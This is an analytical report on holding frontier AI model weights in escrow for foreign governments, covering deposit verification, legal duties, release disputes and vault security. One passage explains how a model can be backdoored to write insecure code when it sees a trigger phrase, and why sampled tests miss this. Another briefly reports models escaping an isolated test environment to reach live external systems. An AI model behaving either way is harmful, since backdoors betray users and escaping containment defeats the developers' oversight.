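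Live services may also use more than one model. In Moonshot's tests of K3 against its rivals, Claude Fable 5's safeguards passed requests to another model on 35 per cent of the tasks in one programming benchmark and on 13 of 80 tasks in another that included cyber security. If an agent compared the deposit's answers on such tasks with those of the live service, it would partly be comparing the deposit with the wrong model. A government is most likely to want frontier weights for these same tasks.

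The developer could turn off the safeguards for the agent's account. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government evaluators tested closed models with their safeguards off when comparing them with K3. But the developer would then know which requests come from the agent, and could answer them with whatever model it deposited. The beneficiary can help by supplying questions it has already sent as an ordinary customer and the answers it received. The developer would have had no reason to treat those requests differently. Some of the questions will be confidential, however, and the safeguards will have affected some of the answers.

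#### What a match can't rule out

If the answers match over a few thousand varied questions, the agent can be fairly confident that the developer has not deposited a much weaker model. Such a substitution is the fraud that would harm the beneficiary most directly, and the easiest for a reluctant developer to commit.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to exclude. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it sees a particular phrase, and then to write insecure code or give useless answers. If the agent examines 1,100 answers and finds nothing suspicious, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of similar questions trigger such behaviour. That limit does not cover questions containing a secret phrase, because they are unlike the ones tested. Comparing the deposited model's answers with the live model's will not reveal the behaviour either if both models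 have it, because their answers will match.

A foreign government already takes some of this risk when it uses the live service. The risk grows after release because the government will probably give the model more sensitive work once it runs on government machines, and the developer will no longer be there to fix newly discovered faults.

### How fast a deposit ages

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines models' scores on many tests into an index. It found that the lead on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times between yearly deposits.

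Usual escrow schedules are already faster than that. Escode offers daily automatic copying or a new deposit with every major release, and Codekeeper considers manual deposits too slow for AI. A day is ample time to copy 1.56 TB. But a permanent connection between a developer's weights and an outside company would give thieves another way in, and a released model's weights do not change every day. A sensible schedule would combine a full deposit for each new model with more frequent copies of the smaller parts that change between releases, such as classifiers and inference code.

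Testing would then become the slowest step. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. Outside engineers spent part of that time getting their software ready with Moonshot's help. If an escrow agent needed the same eleven days to get a new model running, more than a fifth of the median seven-week lead would pass before testing began. The agent would have to keep the previous model until the new one passed, so that the beneficiary always had a working deposit.

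A deposit loses its value more slowly than changes in the leading model suggest. The new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and it often comes from another developer, whose models the agreement doesn't cover. A government with a deposit from one company can't expect to hold the world's best model at all times. It needs to know how far its copy has fallen behind newer models at the work it wants done.

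In cyber security, a model that is eighteen months old seems to be much worse than a current one. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on a simulated attack on a company network. The best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one available eighteen months earlier. A ministry that used an eighteen-month-old deposit to look for weaknesses in its own systems would probably miss many that an attacker with a current model could find.

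Old models also become easier to replace. Woodward and Rogoyski report that improved methods halve the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. After two years, a country could train an equivalent model with roughly an eighth of the original computing power, or might find one that anyone can download. But such a substitute can fall short on some tasks, as K3 did. In a test of 41 recent flaws in Google's V8 software, the strongest closed models gained full control in about 20 cases on average and K3 in none, although K3's scores on general tests were close to theirs. For this kind of work, a deposited closed model would have been worth much more than the best free alternative, even some months after its release.

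Once the developer's government orders a cut-off, the updates stop and the deposited model becomes increasingly outdated. The protection lasts longest if the final deposit was recent, so a developer that expected such an order and wanted to weaken the escrow could delay its next deposit. A short deadline for depositing each model after its public launch would make the delay visible.

### Handing the model over

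Once the notice and dispute procedure in the agreement is complete, the agent sends the beneficiary the files and the key. Copying the files takes minutes. How soon the beneficiary has a working service depends almost entirely on whether it already has the chips and staff to run the model.

The eight chips that are enough for a test would serve only a small number of people. Moonshot recommends running K3 on groups of 64 or more chips with very fast connections between them. At the prices above, 64 chips would cost about $1.9 million to $3.2 million. They would draw roughly 80 to 115 kilowatts, based on Woodward and Rogoyski's figures of 130 to 180 megawatts for 100,000 chips. The number of officials the group could serve depends on how long their requests are and how quickly they need answers. A government that wanted the model for several ministries and its critical industries would need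 many such groups, preferably at more than one site.

Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of national capacity to run AI models for government and critical infrastructure at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Testing models and training people to operate them would cost tens of millions more each year. Most medium-sized countries could afford this, which is far less than the billions needed to compete at the frontier, but they have to spend the money before the cut-off. Power and cooling equipment can take years to arrive, and a government that has just blocked access to a model may also block the sale of chips. For open models, Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep both the weights and the capacity to run them, and the same advice applies to a deposit.

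A government could use the chips to run open models for everyday work, then switch them to the deposited model if the agent ever released it. This would also give its engineers practice, since running K3 involves many of the same problems as running a closed model of similar size. The engineers would still be new to the developer's own software on the day of release, but the developer could help by letting them read the agent's verification report and the operating instructions in advance. These documents would reveal something about the model's design but none of its weights.

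## The agent's legal duties and disputes over release

If the developer and the government disagree about whether a release condition has occurred, each will want the escrow agent to take its side. The agent will look for the answer in the escrow agreement, and general law adds fairly little to its terms.

### What the agent owes

American courts often call an escrow agent a fiduciary, but the agent's duty is much narrower than a fiduciary's usual duty to put another's interests before its own. In *Summit Financial Holdings v Continental Lawyers Title Company* (2002), the Supreme Court of California held that an escrow agent's fiduciary duty to the parties to the escrow is to carry out their instructions strictly. The agent had paid a loan's original lender, as instructed, although it knew that the lender had passed the loan to another company. The court held that the agent owed nothing to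 that company, which was not a party to the escrow. An agent could likewise owe nothing to a government that relied on an ally's escrow agreement without signing it.

English judges are more likely to start from the contract. In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), the Court of Appeal treated loyalty as the distinguishing duty of a fiduciary. An agent that serves a developer and a government equally can't be loyal to both once they are in dispute. Probably only a few of its duties are fiduciary, such as not using the weights for its own profit and not secretly helping one side. Its duties on storage, testing, notices and release come from the contract.

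The firms' documents support this reading. In its terms for British public bodies, NCC Group (2022) lists its "duties" as office tasks, such as issuing its standard agreement or reviewing the client's version. An Iron Mountain form went before Louisiana's Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) as part of a contract for the state's video gaming software. One clause makes the firm an independent contractor and rules out a partnership, joint venture or employment relationship. It does not mention fiduciary duties, so a court might still impose some.

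Strict compliance with the release procedure protects an agent. An agent that released the weights a day early because the government's need was urgent would not have that protection. Iron Mountain's *Three-Party Escrow Service Agreement* (2005) committed the firm to "strictly follow" the release procedure, but only to use "commercially reasonable efforts" for its other services.

The agent also stays neutral by not judging who is right. Under the Louisiana form, it need not "inquire into the truth of, or evaluate the merit of" what either side tells it. A British agreement from about December 2016, with Transport for London as the beneficiary, likewise lets the agent assume in good faith that any document it receives is genuine and true. The agreement is published on Contracts Finder, the government's database of public contracts. Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*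 notes that agents typically resist any liability for releasing source code.

The Louisiana form requires Iron Mountain to protect confidentiality with the same care it takes of its own confidential information, and never less than reasonable care. This is a weak standard for frontier weights, because an escrow firm's own secrets are mostly contracts and customer records. The London agreement requires the "strictest confidence and secrecy", which sounds stronger, but it doesn't specify what protections the agent must install, as a contract for weights would have to.

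#### When the agent wants to leave

The clauses that let an agent resign may be more dangerous to a government than those that limit the agent's duties. Under the Louisiana form, Iron Mountain can end the agreement on 60 days' notice at any time after the first year. If the depositor and beneficiary do not then jointly name another agent within 60 days, Iron Mountain returns physical deposits to the depositor and erases electronic ones. A developer that wanted to end the escrow could refuse to sign the joint instructions naming a new agent, and the government would lose the deposit. A home state could get the same result by persuading the agent to resign.

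The London agreement handles the choice of a new custodian better. If the parties can't agree on one within 14 days, either can ask the president of the British Computer Society, a professional body, to choose. But the whole process must finish within the agent's 30-day notice period, or the deposit goes back to the supplier. The agent may also transfer the agreement to another firm just by giving written notice, while the supplier and Transport for London each need the other parties' consent. Iron Mountain's customers had no formal say when NCC Group bought its escrow business, and a similar clause would leave a beneficiary of escrowed weights in much the same position.

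### Whether anyone can own the weights

If an escrow agent goes bankrupt, it matters whether the law regards weights as property. An owner can usually recover property that a bankrupt company was holding, while someone with only a contractual claim generally has to wait in line with the other creditors and may get very little.

Hill Dickinson's *Property (Digital Assets) Act 2025* explains that English law traditionally recognises two kinds of personal property. "Things in possession" are physical objects, and "things in action" are rights that a person can enforce only through legal proceedings, such as debts. A drive that holds the weights is a thing in possession and any copyright in the weights is a thing in action, but the weights file itself fits neither category.

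Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that someone who works on another person's goods, such as a car mechanic, can often keep them until the owner pays. This right is called a lien. In *Your Response v Datateam*, a company acting as custodian of a magazine publisher's subscriber database claimed a lien over the data. The Court of Appeal ruled against it in March 2014 because an electronic database cannot legally be possessed, according to Inner Temple Library's *Your Response Ltd v Datateam Business Media Ltd* (2014). The company could control the data in practice, but the judges distinguished this from physical possession. Mondaq's *Intangible property, such as electronic databases, may not be subject to liens* adds that they saw a powerful case for changing the law but thought that Parliament should do it.

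An unpaid escrow agent therefore has no such lien over weights that it holds electronically, but it doesn't need one, because both the Louisiana form and the London agreement let it refuse to release anything until its fees are paid. A government should therefore be ready to pay the developer's overdue bill as well as its own.

Parliament has since passed the *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, which came into force on 2 December 2025 in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Yang (2025), in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, points out that it has a single substantive provision, under which a thing can be property even if it is neither a thing in possession nor a thing in action. The Act does not list what qualifies, leaving that to the courts. It also does not mention possession, so it does not by itself overturn the ruling on liens.

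Weights will probably be hard to classify as property. According to IRIS Merlin, a database of media law, the courts look for something that other people can identify, that its holder can transfer and control exclusively, and that is "rivalrous", which generally means that only one person can use it at a time. A bitcoin meets this last test because its owner no longer has it after sending it to someone else. A developer still has its weights after sending a copy to an escrow agent or having one stolen. In this respect weights are closer to information, which English law still does not treat as property, as SCL's *Information is Still Not Property* explains. The developer can stop others from misusing a secret, but that right comes from the law of confidence, not from ownership. American courts do treat trade secrets as property for some purposes.

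The same difficulty affects a trust, under which one person owns property for another's benefit. A trust needs property, so one that covered only "the weights" might fail in an English court. A developer could avoid this problem by putting the physical drives, and whatever copyright exists, into the trust. Copyright alone would be a weak basis because a training process, not a person, sets the numbers.

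### Bankruptcy of the agent or the developer

If the agent becomes insolvent while the weights are on its own drives, a liquidator, who sells a failed company's assets to pay its creditors, can sell the drives but has no right to sell the model. Under the London agreement, the deposit remains its owner's "confidential and intellectual property". A careless sale of equipment could still give a stranger the files, and a court order would not reliably recover every copy.

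More likely, the service would just stop. Guards and engineers leave when nobody pays them. An English liquidator can disclaim an unprofitable contract, which leaves customers to claim damages from a company with little money. In the United States, a freeze on claims against the bankrupt company might prevent the developer or the government from moving the deposit without the court's permission. The Louisiana form has no clause on Iron Mountain's own insolvency.

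A careful agreement could fix most of this. The developer could buy the drives, mark them clearly as its own, and leave them with the agent, so that they never became the agent's property. The parties could name a successor agent and pay several months of security costs into a separate account. American courts often refuse to enforce a clause that ends a contract because one side goes bankrupt, so the right to move the deposit should arise before bankruptcy, for example when the agent's cash falls below an agreed level.

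Lawyers have given much more thought to the supplier's bankruptcy. In the United States, a bankrupt company can "reject" a contract it no longer wants to perform. Meisler, Esteves and colleagues (2018), in *Trademarks & Section 365(n)*, describe a 1985 appeal ruling that a licensee lost its rights to the technology when the owner rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. The licensee may now treat the licence as over, or keep the rights it had just before the bankruptcy if it keeps paying royalties. Cooley's *Section 365(n)* (2008) reproduces the text, which also covers "any agreement supplementary to such contract". That is why the Louisiana form declares itself supplementary to the main contract, and why Cooley's *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) includes source-code escrow among the agreements a licensee can keep.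 The bankrupt company's trustee may not interfere with a licensee's right to collect the material from a third party.

According to FindLaw's *Protecting Your Intellectual Property License in Bankruptcy*, the licensee gives up maintenance and upgrades and gets no rights in anything the company creates after filing for bankruptcy. A government licensee would get the last model deposited but no later ones.

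A government would also need a licence to the weights. If it merely pays for a model's answers over the internet, it has no such licence, and section 365(n) would give it no claim to the weights. The main contract should therefore grant a licence from the first day and forbid its use until release. Even then, section 365(n) helps only if the developer is bankrupt, and governments most fear being cut off by a solvent developer.

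### A dispute from claim to release

Suppose a developer stops serving a government because the developer's home state has ordered it to. The government calls this a serious breach of their contract, and the developer replies that obeying the law is not a breach. If they had signed the London agreement, the dispute could run as follows, assuming the developer uses all the time it is allowed and the government acts immediately.

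| Day | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The government sends a sworn declaration with evidence, and the agent forwards it to the developer | No limit |
| 14 | The developer denies that a release condition has occurred, and the agent keeps the deposit | 14 days |
| 14 | The government asks for an independent expert | 90 days |
| 21 | The developer has rejected the agent's choice of expert, and the two sides agree on another | 7 days |
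| 28 | Both sides send the expert their evidence | 5 working days |
| 35 | The expert rules for the government | 14 days from referral, or as soon as practicable afterwards |
| 42 | The agent releases the deposit | 5 working days |

Six weeks is optimistic. If the two sides can't agree on an expert, the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, appoints one, and the agreement sets no deadline for the appointment. The expert may take longer than 14 days. A breach also counts as a release condition only if the supplier fails to fix it within the time the main contract allows, which could add weeks before day 0. However, the losing side can challenge the expert's decision in court only if it contains a manifest error.

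Release can take longer under American agreements. Under the Louisiana form, Iron Mountain has five business days to pass on the government's request, and the developer then has twenty to object, so five weeks can pass before a formal dispute begins. Each side picks an arbitrator, and those two choose a single arbitrator to decide the case. The form limits written arguments to ten pages and the hearing to two days, but sets no deadline for choosing the arbitrator or for the decision. Iron Mountain may also start an interpleader at any point, asking a court to decide who is entitled to the deposit. Such litigation could easily last a year.

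The 2005 agreement is quicker at the start, allowing two business days for the notice and ten for the objection. But if either side refuses to arbitrate, the firm can take the matter to court, so a developer could cause a delay by refusing.

In an interview in *Software escrow* (O'Connell, 2024), Alex McCulloch of Escode describes standard terms very like those in the London agreement and says that supplier and customer can negotiate different periods. A government with enough bargaining power could ask for a three-day objection period and an expert chosen in advance, which might shorten the process from six weeks to about three and a half.

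A bank can often tolerate a six-week wait for release, but a government that uses the model over the internet loses access as soon as that wait begins. After release, it still has to get the model working. Outside engineers took up to eleven days to do this with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, with the developer's help. The government could therefore be without the model for nearly eight weeks, which is longer than the median leading model stays in the lead. That gap may not matter much for drafting reports, but it would be serious if the government was using the model to find flaws in the software that runs its power grid.

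The developer can also defeat a valid claim by restoring the service, because both the Louisiana form and the London agreement let the supplier answer that it has fixed the problem. A home state could suspend its order on day 13, reimpose it a week later and force the government to start again with a new declaration. An agreement for weights should add up interruptions, so that, for example, a total of ten days without service in any two months would support a claim.

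### Who can judge a political condition

Under standard escrow agreements, the agent checks only that it has received the right documents on time. It does not have to decide whether a superpower has broken its word, which no private firm could do. One signed denial from the developer is enough to freeze the deposit. The main weakness is that the developer can issue a denial so easily, and that somebody else then has to settle a question the usual procedures were not designed for.

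An independent expert can tell whether a supplier failed to repair a ticketing system. It is harder to imagine a software specialist ruling on whether a national security order excused a developer from its promises, or a foreign government accepting the result. The London agreement also lets the agent's chief executive propose the expert, so a private company's executive could propose who decides a dispute between two states.

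An outside tribunal could judge disputes over release. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague already administers disputes between governments and companies, and the parties could appoint a standing panel when they signed the agreement instead of searching for arbitrators during a crisis. Under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, an emergency arbitrator should rule within 15 days of receiving the file. But arbitrators will hesitate to order a release at that stage because, unlike almost any other interim measure, it can't be reversed. A tribunal would settle who decides but do less to reduce delay, and it wouldn't help an agent whose own government forbids it to obey the ruling.

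The release condition can instead be a fact that leaves the agent little to judge. The United States and Iran used such a condition in January 1981 to end the hostage crisis. Nearly $8 billion in Iranian assets went into an escrow account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank, and the money moved once Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran. Neither bank had to decide who was to blame for the crisis. The hostages' departure was a political matter, but no one could dispute that it had occurred.

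Commercial escrow contracts sometimes make a similar distinction. In one NCC Group clause, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Release Events Clause in Contracts*, the supplier seems to get 14 days to object only when the customer alleges that the supplier failed to do something. For the other conditions, a declaration with supporting documents appears to be enough for release. A clause from another escrow firm, DSI, also on Law Insider, allows a short period for objections under certain conditions, while others seem to lead straight to release. The drafters evidently thought some events, such as a court order winding up a company, were easy enough to prove that the supplier needed no chance to object.

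For weights, the trigger could be a set number of days on which test requests from several independent monitors went unanswered, much as ICANN measures failures at a domain registry. The monitors would have to be outside the beneficiary's control, since a government that wanted the weights could block its own connection and blame the developer.

Even a carefully measured trigger can miss a real loss of service or release a model when it shouldn't. A developer could keep the service running but quietly answer with a weaker model, which monitors would miss unless they also tested quality. A developer could also take a model offline after discovering a dangerous fault, and the trigger would then release that model to a foreign government. The agreement could try to exclude such cases by allowing release only if users in the home state still have access. That condition would not have been met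 in June 2026, when the American directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for everyone. It might be better to exclude safety pauses that an independent evaluator confirms within a few days, although this puts some judgement back into the process.

I expect the parties to end up arguing about what happens by default. Under the standard agreements, the agent keeps the deposit until the beneficiary wins. The parties could reverse this by requiring the agent to release the weights once the monitors confirm a cut-off, unless the developer obtains a tribunal order blocking it within, say, ten days. Developers have a strong objection, because a wrongful release is permanent, unlike a wrongful delay. A temporary operator, like the ones ICANN appoints for failed registries, is a possible compromise.

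### Holding a government to its promises

Once the government has the weights, the developer becomes the party that needs legal protection. The Louisiana form lets the beneficiary use the deposit only to continue the benefits of the main contract, and requires it to keep the material confidential. The London agreement has a similar limit. A contract for frontier weights might also forbid the government to use the model in offensive cyber operations, to train it further or to share it with allies. But both escrow agreements end on release, and the agent has no duty to check what happens afterwards. The developer can't see how anyone uses the model either, because it is on government machines.

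If the developer did discover a breach, it would face state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally do not judge another country's government. The rule has large exceptions for business dealings. Under Britain's State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign government usually can't claim immunity in a case about a commercial contract, or in court proceedings connected with an arbitration it agreed to in writing. The American Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 has comparable exceptions, and under it an activity's nature, not its purpose, determines whether it is commercial. A licence for weights would have a good chance of counting as commercial even if the army was the customer.

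Winning such a case may achieve little. An English court can't issue an injunction against a foreign government without that government's written consent, so it could not order a foreign ministry to stop using the model or to delete a copy. The developer could ask for damages, but unless the government had agreed otherwise, the developer could collect them only from property the government uses for commercial purposes, not from embassies or military equipment. The developer might sue in the beneficiary's own courts, but that country's parliament could change the law if it considered the model vital.

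The developer should therefore ask the government, before depositing anything, for a written waiver of its immunity from lawsuits, injunctions and the seizure of assets. It could also insist that the beneficiary be a separate public company, which has much less immunity under the British Act than a ministry. The government could back its promise with money in a commercial account abroad, which it would forfeit if an arbitrator found a breach. This is the bond that Patell and Guest propose for the United States, with the beneficiary paying.

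All of these remedies depend on somebody noticing the breach, and none can retrieve a copy that has reached an ally. A developer that cares about the limits would do better to have an independent operator run the released model and keep records of its use, though a government that wants the weights because it fears depending on outsiders may well refuse this arrangement.

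## Security against theft by states

An escrow agreement binds only its signatories, so it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from trying to steal the weights before a release condition is met. Neither the developer nor the beneficiary could undo a successful theft. An agent that holds frontier weights therefore needs defences that can withstand a state, a much harder standard than banks and software suppliers expect it to meet.

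### RAND's five security levels

The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. It describes five kinds of attacker and the protection a company would need against each, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. Each level of protection includes all those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections it adds |
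|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Access controls, multifactor authentication, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Very few people with access, joint approval of sensitive actions, software that makes the weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
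| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Frontier model weights held in escrow would interest leading intelligence agencies, so the vault should reach at least SL4. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can mount the kind of operation SL4 is meant to stop more than 100 times a year. SL5 is meant to stop the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most. A model that can find flaws in critical software could well be the target of such an operation.

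RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not about the top two. Some thought SL3's protections would stop anyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation. The upper levels are therefore informed estimates, and RAND says they are not a complete standard.

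*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) gives a more detailed plan for the top level. It is a first draft, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The plan assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion to spend. It would put the weights on a network with no outside connection, in rooms built to the American rules for handling secret intelligence. The rooms would generally have no windows, and shielding would block the faint radio signals that computers give off, which can reveal the data inside them. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Guards would have to respond to an alarm within five or fifteen minutes, depending on how the site stores its material.

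The draft also limits how much data can physically leave the area that holds the weights. A fast connection can copy files the size of Kimi K3's in about 21 minutes, but a line that carried only one megabit a second would take 144 days. A thief who had already broken in would probably need to stay hidden for months to copy them all.

An escrow agent would have one advantage over a developer, which is that it could keep an encrypted copy of the weights on drives in a locked room with no network, and take it out only for testing or release. A developer has to stay connected to the internet to serve its customers, and RAND thinks that existing products and practices cannot protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. An escrow agent would still need the building, guards and trustworthy staff, but it could do without much of the unfinished research on securing a model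 that people use every day.

### What escrow firms say about their vaults

Escode's *Escrow Vaults* describes physical vaults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands, with blast-proof construction, steel doors, cameras, round-the-clock security and a permanent log of who enters. Customers can also choose a virtual vault in the cloud, where staff need multifactor authentication and special hardware backs the encryption. Escode's customer FAQ says that the firm encrypts deposits with AES-256, a widely used and very strong method, and that only a "select, security-cleared team" manages the vaults' contents. Escode's rival EscrowTech has one vault on its own site and another inside a granite mountain in Utah.

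These measures would stop burglars and many hackers, but a spy is more likely to bribe an employee or steal a password than to blow open a door. The encryption is almost certainly strong enough, but it won't protect the weights if a spy also obtains the key. "Security-cleared" could mean anything from a criminal records check to the vetting that governments give intelligence officers, and Escode doesn't specify the level or who grants the clearance.

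On this evidence, Escode's vaults roughly match SL2, with some features of higher levels. The firm may do much more than it publishes, since a detailed description would help an attacker. It has not disclosed how many people have access, whether one person can open a vault alone, whether the equipment has any shielding, or whether it has ever hired a team to try to steal a deposit. A developer and a government would need confidential answers to all these questions before signing anything.

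#### ISO 27001 and SOC 2

Escrow firms usually offer certificates as evidence of their security. EscrowTech, Escode's *Built for Regulatory Alignment* and Codekeeper's *Security Portal* all advertise certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. To earn it, a firm assesses its own risks, chooses measures to address them, and shows an outside auditor that it follows its procedures and reviews them regularly. A firm that reasonably decides criminals are its main threat can pass with a system that would not stop an intelligence service.

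An ISO 27001 certificate may also cover only part of a business. BSI's *Certificate of Registration* (2025), issued to the British records-storage company Restore, covers the storage, transport and destruction of records under a particular version of the company's list of controls. The IT company Redcentric's certificate, *ISO 27001 2022 Information Security Management* (2025), states that it relates to the management system and "not to the products or services". An escrow firm's customer should therefore ask to see the list of controls and check that the certificate covers the vault where the weights would be stored.

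SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. An independent accountant examines a firm's controls against set criteria for security, and for availability, confidentiality and other matters if the firm chooses to include them. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report, which EscrowTech obtains every year, also covers whether they worked over a period of months. This is useful evidence that a firm does what it claims, such as promptly canceling the accounts of employees who leave.

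The accountant mostly checks records and samples of the firm's own controls. Neither examination requires anyone to attack the firm with a state's skill and patience. RAND's levels require testing that is closer to such an attack. At SL3, an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design tries to break in, and at SL4, testers repeatedly try to get the weights out. A government would learn much more from such a team's report than from either certificate.

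### Where a deposit is exposed

Weights are easiest to protect when nobody is moving or using them. During a transfer over the internet, an attacker can look for weaknesses in both the developer's and the escrow agent's networks. Sending the weights on drives by courier avoids this problem, but thieves can rob or bribe the courier. The developer can reduce this risk by encrypting the drives and sending the key separately, so that someone who steals only the drives cannot read the files.

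To test the weights, the agent must decrypt them and run them on a large server with other people's software. Some chips offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial chips fall short of what SL5 requires. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for instance, depend on a protected area of the server's main processor for some of their security, and the makers of such chips do not claim that they resist physical attacks. For now, an agent would have to rely mainly on a sealed room and on erasing the working copies after each test.

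The smaller files in a deposit also need protection, because inference code and technical documents may reveal how the developer built the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of this knowledge can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. An employee who could not smuggle out a terabyte of weights might still remember the most valuable parts of a design.

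Releasing the weights from escrow exposes them to theft again, when everyone involved knows they are about to move. The developer's home state and its rivals may be watching closely. After the handover, the beneficiary becomes responsible for preventing theft, and its officials will probably have less experience guarding a frontier model than the developer has.

#### Insiders and owners

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious danger. A state can pay or threaten an employee, or get its own candidate hired. Some of the experts thought that a company could not secure its weights unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Escode could easily do this because an escrow agent has no researchers who need to use the model. But with a small team, a foreign service needs to learn only a few names. RAND's SL5 accordingly includes personal protection for people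 who handle sensitive material.

SL4's vetting of investors would be awkward for a firm owned by a private equity fund. A government would want to know whose money TDR Capital manages, as well as who works in the vault, and it would have to ask again each time the firm was sold.

Giving outside organisations access to AI models for testing raises similar problems. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists dangers of such access to closed models, identified with the help of experts. They include stolen credentials, accidental exposure and access that continues after it should have ended. The last is a particular risk in escrow, where deposits may stay for decades while employees, contractors and owners change.

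#### Escode's ties to its former owner

Escode's separation from NCC Group is a current example. Before the sale, NCC Group's security centre monitored Escode's virtual vault around the clock and, according to Escode's *Why smart software vendors offer software escrow*, NCC Group's infrastructure hosted the portal customers used to make deposits.

NCC Group promised to provide Escode with services covering finance, personnel, IT support and governance for 12 months after the sale. NCC Group will earn £4.9 million from these services by the end of May 2027, and the parties can extend the IT services by six months. The announcement does not make clear whether the services include monitoring the vaults, or whether any NCC Group employee can access a deposit. In June 2026 Escode's website referred to "our" security centre, but this wording leaves it unclear who runs the centre.

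Such arrangements are normal when a company sells a division, and may well be safer than a sudden separation. But an attacker who got into NCC Group's systems during this period might find a route into Escode's. A developer could wait until the services end before depositing weights, or insist on storage that NCC Group cannot access.

#### Breaches at other firms that guard secrets

None of these Escode pages gives a history of lost or stolen deposits. Even a clean record would be weak evidence of security, because RAND notes that most advanced intruders, such as state agencies, go undetected for years. An escrow firm may also have escaped attack because it held nothing that a leading state badly wanted.

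RAND describes breaches at two other firms whose business is to protect people's data. The attack on LastPass, which stores customers' passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix had been available for more than two years. At Kaspersky, which sells security software, attackers infected employees' iPhones with spyware. Neither firm keeps escrow deposits, so these cases cannot show how a physical vault would fare. They do show that attackers can target employees' phones and home computers, which an escrow agent's vault would not protect.

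### How AI changes the threat

AI models can now do some of the work that once required a skilled team of attackers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment that included a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and that the strongest completed the attack in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3, which anyone can download, reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts.

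With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, an attacker whose failures went unnoticed would have about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. Those attempts might cost little. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said a full attempt at a similar exercise, using a public model, cost about £65.

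A well-run vault would be a much harder target. Woodward and Rogoyski take the results as evidence about weakly defended networks. The evaluators had also turned off the closed models' safeguards. The National Cyber Security Centre found that current models tend to make noisy attacks that defenders can detect fairly easily, so it may be unrealistic to assume that 22 failures would go unnoticed. A simulated office network also has no guards, and we can learn little from it about drives that aren't connected to anything.

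Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that AI so far helps attackers exploit familiar weaknesses on a larger scale, without giving them a way into properly maintained systems. This may soon change. They also cite Anthropic's report that a preview of its most advanced model, working on its own, had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. RAND's 2024 estimates of what less capable attackers can do may already be too low, because RAND assumed that only more capable attackers would have a supply of flaws unknown to everyone else.

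An escrow agent could keep the weights offline, but it would still need email, personnel records and a system to control its doors. A foreign service that broke into these systems could learn who has access, when the next deposit will arrive, and which employees are in debt. Automated attacks make this preparation easier, even if a person has to carry out the theft.

### Compared with the developers

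A thief will look for the least protected copy, which may be the developer's own. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, no AI company met SL3 in July 2025. In a talk called *Security*, a co-author of the SL5 draft said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected this to become less common. Woodward and Rogoyski describe OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models, running in what the company believed was an isolated test environment, had found an unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

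Developers have far more money than an escrow firm and are trying to improve their security. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer for their contributions, although this does not mean either company has adopted the draft. The task force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but none of them has to make that decision.

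RAND counts every less secure copy as a separate route to the weights, so even a careful escrow agent adds to the total risk. Suppose the developer and the agent each have a 10 per cent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 19 per cent. If the developer cuts its risk to 1 per cent and the agent's stays the same, the total is still almost 11 per cent. As developers get better at protecting their models, they therefore have stronger grounds for refusing to deposit a copy with an agent that hasn't kept up.

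### Why the agent would need a state's help

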